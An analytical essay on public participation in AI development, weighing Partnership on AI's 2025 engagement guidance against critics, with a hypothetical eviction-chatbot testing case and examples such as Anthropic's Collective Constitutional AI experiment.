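Suppose a company plans to release a general-purpose chatbot in eight weeks and wants outsiders to test it for failures first. The company would choose the advanced and general-purpose type in the tool, then risk and failure assessment. Partnership on AI warns that this combination is difficult because testers need early access, may see harmful material, and are hard to select when a system has so many uses.

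The company picks one use, renters asking for help after an eviction notice, because inviting a cross-section of the public might produce little. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees recalled an exercise that asked members of the public about AI models in general. It lacked focus, and the company involved did not think it had a useful impact. The company in this example instead recruits 20 renters and organizers through a tenants' association, following PAI's advice to work with intermediaries and to seek out critics and people at greater risk of harm. Focusing on one use leaves medical advice, immigration and everything else untested.

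Before the sessions, managers decide what the testers can influence, and privately agree that the release date is not negotiable. The company pays the testers, provides interpreters, accepts voice recordings and written comments, and has a counselor available. PAI also recommends negotiating the company's NDA requirements and adopting legal protections for testers who criticize the product. The lawyers agree to shorten the NDA but not to drop it.

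The testers discover that the chatbot gives wrong deadlines for answering court papers. A renter who relied on it could lose a case, and a home, without being heard. The testers ask the company to block answers about eviction until it has fixed the problem. PAI advises letting product teams return to earlier stages of development when participants find problems like this. With two weeks left before release, the company instead adds a line telling users to consult a lawyer. It releases the chatbot on schedule and announces that renters helped make it safe.

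That announcement is participant washing, even though the company followed most of the advice and treated the testers well in every respect except the one that mattered to them. The trouble began when managers ruled out a delay and didn't say so during recruitment, when PAI recommends explaining how the company will use feedback. The NDA then kept the testers from contradicting the announcement. It also restored the company's deniability, since outsiders couldn't easily show that it had known about the deadlines. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues about a similar use of participation: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

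A better NDA, or none, would have made the false claim riskier, and so would publishing the faults that testers reported next to the changes the company made. Neither step would have corrected the deadlines. Someone who took the renters' side needed the power to block the eviction answers or delay the release.

### The case to executives

Partnership on AI makes a separate case to executives because they control budgets and deadlines. It argues that engagement reduces harm and reputational risk, leads to products that suit more people, and builds trust that encourages adoption. The case opens with a forecast, from an unnamed report, that AI revenue will reach at least $1.5 trillion in 2040. The forecast is for the whole market, with no estimate of how much of that revenue depends on consulting the public.

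PAI tells executives that engagement usually takes a small percentage of a research and development budget: "Think hundreds of thousands rather than millions." It gives no source or breakdown, and doesn't say whether the figure covers a project, a product or a year. The estimate looks high for a single exercise. The 240 hours of facilitation that a Diverse Voices review needs would cost $24,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, plus a few thousand dollars for panelists. But the estimate may be too low for the continuous engagement Park prefers, since five specialists costing $200,000 a year each would come to $1 million. It also appears to cover only direct spending, while PAI lists delay and the loss of a competitive edge among the risks of poor engagement.

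Executives also have little evidence of the benefits, though they may be real. Partnership on AI acknowledges that harms make headlines more often than companies share their successes, and its page for executives describes no case in which engagement saved a company money. Groves and colleagues partly explain this by noting that the labs have little incentive to publish what they do.

Even a sound business case would favor some people over others. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, where commercial motives dominated, 58% of practitioners involved typical users. A developer profits from consulting rejected rental applicants, who aren't its customers, mainly if doing so prevents a lawsuit or a scandal. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often appeal to long-term profit to persuade their leaders. They also found that several studies warn that relying too much on this argument can turn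 responsible AI into a branding exercise.

Legal duties may persuade executives more reliably. Only 28% of Kallina's respondents gave legal requirements as a reason for involving people, but those who did ranked them second among their reasons. Deng and colleagues describe regulation, including rules not yet in force, as a powerful way to secure investment. A law that protected rental applicants would give the developer a reason to consult them even if they were not customers.

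## Where other views differ: who controls the process and who takes part

### Power inside or outside the company

Park settles for engagement run by companies. Her critics doubt that a company can give the public real power while keeping the right to take it back. They would rather put that power outside the company, in law, union contracts or people's ability to refuse.

In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) make the case for law. They argue that citizens of a democracy have a right to shape the practices that govern their lives, and decision-makers answer to them, whereas people at a company's workshop have no such right. Participation organized by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics", they write, and the difference matters most where a system helps to enforce the law. They still want participation in AI to grow, and six of the seven authors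 worked at Google or DeepMind, so they are not arguing against all dealings with companies.

The same paper describes a case in which Māori speakers in New Zealand refused to share language data with companies. In 2018, they recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition and other tools. They kept the recordings from companies, arguing that outsiders would otherwise shape the future of the language. Their refusal worked because they held the data, whereas a renter can't withhold records that a screening company has already bought.

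In *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, a primer published by the research institute Data & Society in March 2026, Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto argue that organizing, bargaining and policy can achieve more than "inclusion of worker perspectives in technology design" when nothing guarantees that workers will benefit. One of their examples is Politico, where an arbitrator found that managers had broken the AI terms of the newsroom's union contract because their AI editorial tools fell short of journalistic standards. Participation in a company workshop gives workers no arbitrator to appeal to. The primer draws on 15 interviews with 21 experts and on existing research, but it does not compare the results of bargaining with those of participation.

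All these routes leave some people out. Mateescu and colleagues cite a Brookings Institution report on the "stark mismatch" between the occupations most exposed to generative AI and those where workers have a union or similar organization. Tenants and patients have no employer to bargain with over the software that ranks them. The primer also describes a federal government that is weakening labor protections and trying to block state AI laws.

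Park replies in her 2025 essay that outside groups already find they must deal with companies directly to secure "some form of public governance". She could add that bargaining also depends on participation, since a union has to learn from its members how a tool affects their work before it can negotiate a clause about it. The main disagreement is over whether company-run engagement helps people gain power elsewhere or lets companies offer engagement as a substitute for that power.

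The published research supports the critics more than it supports Park, though it doesn't settle that question. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight involved them in deciding the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them comment on the model itself, such as its features or decision threshold. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases. No project let participants rule out AI, but that is partly because the researchers searched only for projects designing AI systems.

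One of the 12 interviewees admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of somebody's time, and argued that this was "better than nothing". Delgado and colleagues disagree that this is always true, because token participation can crowd out more serious kinds. Their warning applies to Park's preference for steady steps, even if some are mistakes. Seven of the interviewees were academics, and academics had also scaled back their ambitions under pressure to publish quickly and find funding. Moving participation out of companies would therefore not by itself give participants more control.

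The interviews also raise a problem for Park's fallback of giving employees the authority to act for outsiders. In several projects, UX specialists served as go-betweens and ended up keeping participants and engineers apart. A researcher on one project recalled that these colleagues talked to participants a lot, "but I hardly got to talk to them at all". Giving such employees authority would help, but participants would still depend on someone else's account of what they want.

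Kallina and colleagues found a related gap between advice and practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organizations outside the private sector, including PAI, and identified five expected benefits of involving people, one of which was rebalancing decision-making power. After comparing these benefits with what practitioners told them, they concluded that established practice does little to serve the goals of the guidance.

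### PAI by Park's own standard

Park asks whether affected people, or someone with authority to act for them, can change the result. That question is fair to ask of the 2025 Guidance, since she led it and it covers how others should share decisions.

All 18 task force members worked professionally in AI and digital technology. Partnership on AI (PAI) lists this as a limitation, noting that technology companies already recognize the members as experts and that they earn more than a living wage, unlike many of the people companies try to consult. Six worked for large technology companies. Most of the others came from universities, research institutes and advocacy groups, and a majority of all members identified as belonging to a socially marginalized group. The members included Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster behind the language recordings, so PAI did not pick only people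 comfortable with corporate control.

The expert members drafted the guidelines, which gave them more influence than the Seattle panelists who commented on ABOUT ML in 2019. Anyone could comment on the public draft, but PAI doesn't mention a panel of people from outside the field, like Seattle's, in its account of the process. Park and Yang distinguish inclusion from participation, and in their terms everyone except the experts had only participation.

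Money seems a smaller problem than the choice of members. PAI paid fees to some members, and the only outside help it discloses is travel support from Google and, for one working session, a venue and meals from the MacArthur Foundation. But PAI wanted members with experience of engagement in corporate settings, who are likely to know what companies will accept and to write advice that fits.

Access Now, a digital-rights organization, judged PAI as a whole more harshly when it announced its resignation on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member. It wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI. Access Now had not seen PAI change member companies' attitudes or encourage them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted red lines, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, but recognized that PAI could not adopt that position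 when members' views differed so radically.

Access Now resigned five weeks before PAI announced Park's project, so the resignation is not a judgment on her work. It is also only one member's account, and other advocacy groups stayed. But the complaint matters under Park's standard, because Access Now's staff had a seat and could not see what it changed. Influence inside companies was still a problem in February 2025, when PAI spoke at the PAIRS symposium about the difficulty of finding champions for participation in firms, according to *The Participatory Turn* (Davies and Tennison, 2025).

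### The people most at risk or a cross-section of the public

A company that agrees to share a decision still has to choose whom to share it with. Industry leaders have called for more public input into systems such as ChatGPT, and Groves and colleagues point out that "democratising" AI can mean anything from wider access to shared governance. A representative sample appeals to those who take it to mean governance, because a chatbot's rules apply to all its users, and a random sample balanced for age, income and region has a better claim to speak for them than a group the company picked. Random selection also limits the company's discretion, whereas a team that sets out to consult "the most affected" can still choose the affected people it finds agreeable.

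The best-known example is an experiment that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, published in October 2023 as *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles for judging and revising their answers. For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the population, helped write one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organizers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept those with support across the opinion groups that the software identified, and turned them into principles. About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own.

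Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Participants also wanted answers to be accessible to people with disabilities, and in 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. So a cross-section of the public proposed an idea that Park might have sought from disabled people.

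The companies also kept the final say in later exercises. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held forums with thousands of participants from around the world and asked them, among other things, whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and changed the Spec on some points where they differed. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, which its staff wrote with feedback from outside experts.

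Park replies in the Guidance, where Partnership on AI lists, among the assumptions to avoid, the idea that representative samples are the "gold standard" for all forms of engagement. It tells companies to "design from the margins", which means starting with the people they are least likely to invite. User researchers usually look for the average user, but Partnership on AI recommends looking for atypical ones, such as gay people in places that criminalize same-sex relationships.

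Park's view is stronger when the aim is to find harm, because a random sample can miss the people at risk. If a fault endangers one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody at risk. Even if the sample includes one or two of them, a rule that keeps only widely supported statements may discard what they say. Young (2025) adds in *Participatory AI?* that large representative exercises often produce input too abstract to guide a design and risk diluting the concerns of people with more at stake. Young was an external reviewer of the Guidance, so her agreement with it is not independent support.

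None of these exercises compared the two kinds of participant. Anthropic compared the public's principles with its own, not with principles written by disabled people or refugees. Until someone does, it seems sensible to choose participants according to the question. Renters who have been through an eviction are better placed than a cross-section of the public to notice that a chatbot's legal advice is dangerous. A rule on whether chatbots should offer romance to adults would apply to everyone, so a small group has a weaker claim to settle it.

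Park's position allows this, since she rejects representative samples only as a universal standard. But the Guidance has no rule for telling the two kinds of question apart, so a company could pick whichever group it expects to agree with it. Consulting the most affected people also raises a problem of representation. PAI warns that nobody can speak for a whole community simply by belonging to it.

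### Models that affect nearly everyone

General-purpose models make both approaches harder. Delgado and colleagues doubt that existing participatory methods fit these models. People can help with one element of a system, such as deciding how to measure its performance, but it is unclear how they would share in decisions about collecting vast amounts of data or about the purpose of a model that other companies will adapt. Young notes that the methods most focused on shifting power tend to produce small systems built for one community and rely on long partnerships. Partnership on AI partly agrees, saying it is easier to specify participants for models with narrowly defined tasks.

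Some researchers have trained a model on participants' preferences and used it to vote in their place. One of Delgado's interviewees did this for a system that allocated resources, because volunteers could not keep voting a hundred times a day. Many participants' priorities changed during the exercise, and the interviewee compared modeling their values to "trying to hit a moving target". For example, someone who at first wanted resources nearby might start to wonder about poverty elsewhere.

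The speed of public input depends partly on money. Davies and Tennison argue that a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would pay for public input quickly and at scale. Their organization, Connected by Data, ran a People's Panel alongside the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Eleven randomly selected members of the British public learned about AI governance and proposed actions for government, industry and academia. The panel kept up with the summit, but keeping up with a team that constantly retrains a model is harder. Davies and Tennison accept that such efforts have remained marginal.

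Another objection is that the public lacks the expertise to take part. Some of Delgado's interviewees worried that participants did not know "how the underlying technology works" or could not foresee the effects of design choices. That is a serious obstacle to deciding how to train a model, but much less of one to judging what the model does to people. Stanford's residents did not need to understand the vaccine allocation formula to see that it had passed them over. Specialists cannot fully explain large models either, and Delgado and colleagues take this as a reason to ask whether some systems should exist at all.

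PAI answers in the Guidance that people bring different expertise, and that companies should match them to the issue and provide tutorials or other preparation where participants need it. But preparation takes effort. Birhane and colleagues describe an "epistemic burden" on everyone who has to gather enough information to question or decide, and this burden will be heaviest for people with little free time.

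Disagreement is harder to deal with than any of this. In the 2025 essay, Park calls deciding between conflicting demands "extremely difficult". The Guidance advises companies to treat disagreement as a reason to ask more questions, work with several groups, check what they hear against other studies, and have trusted intermediaries help interpret it. These steps should clear up disagreements that come from a vague question or from treating a varied community as a single group, but they will not settle a real conflict of interests.

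For example, a general-purpose chatbot will get questions about doses of illegal drugs. Harm-reduction workers may want it to answer, because a user who gets no answer may guess and die. Parents who have lost a child to an overdose may want it to refuse. Both groups speak for people at high risk, so Park's priority for the most affected doesn't settle which group to follow. A process like Anthropic's would aim for a rule both groups could accept, perhaps that the chatbot should always explain how to get emergency help, and the company would decide whether the chatbot should answer the questions about doses.

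Park could reply that a company need not settle every conflict in the underlying model. A clinic could set its version to answer such questions and a school could set its own to refuse, with different people advising each. The Guidance already treats customized models as a separate type. This would work for many uses, but people using the general chatbot at home would still get the company's default. The clinic and the school would also be bound by the developer's decisions about what data to train on and whether to release the model, and the people advising them would be consulted too late to change either.
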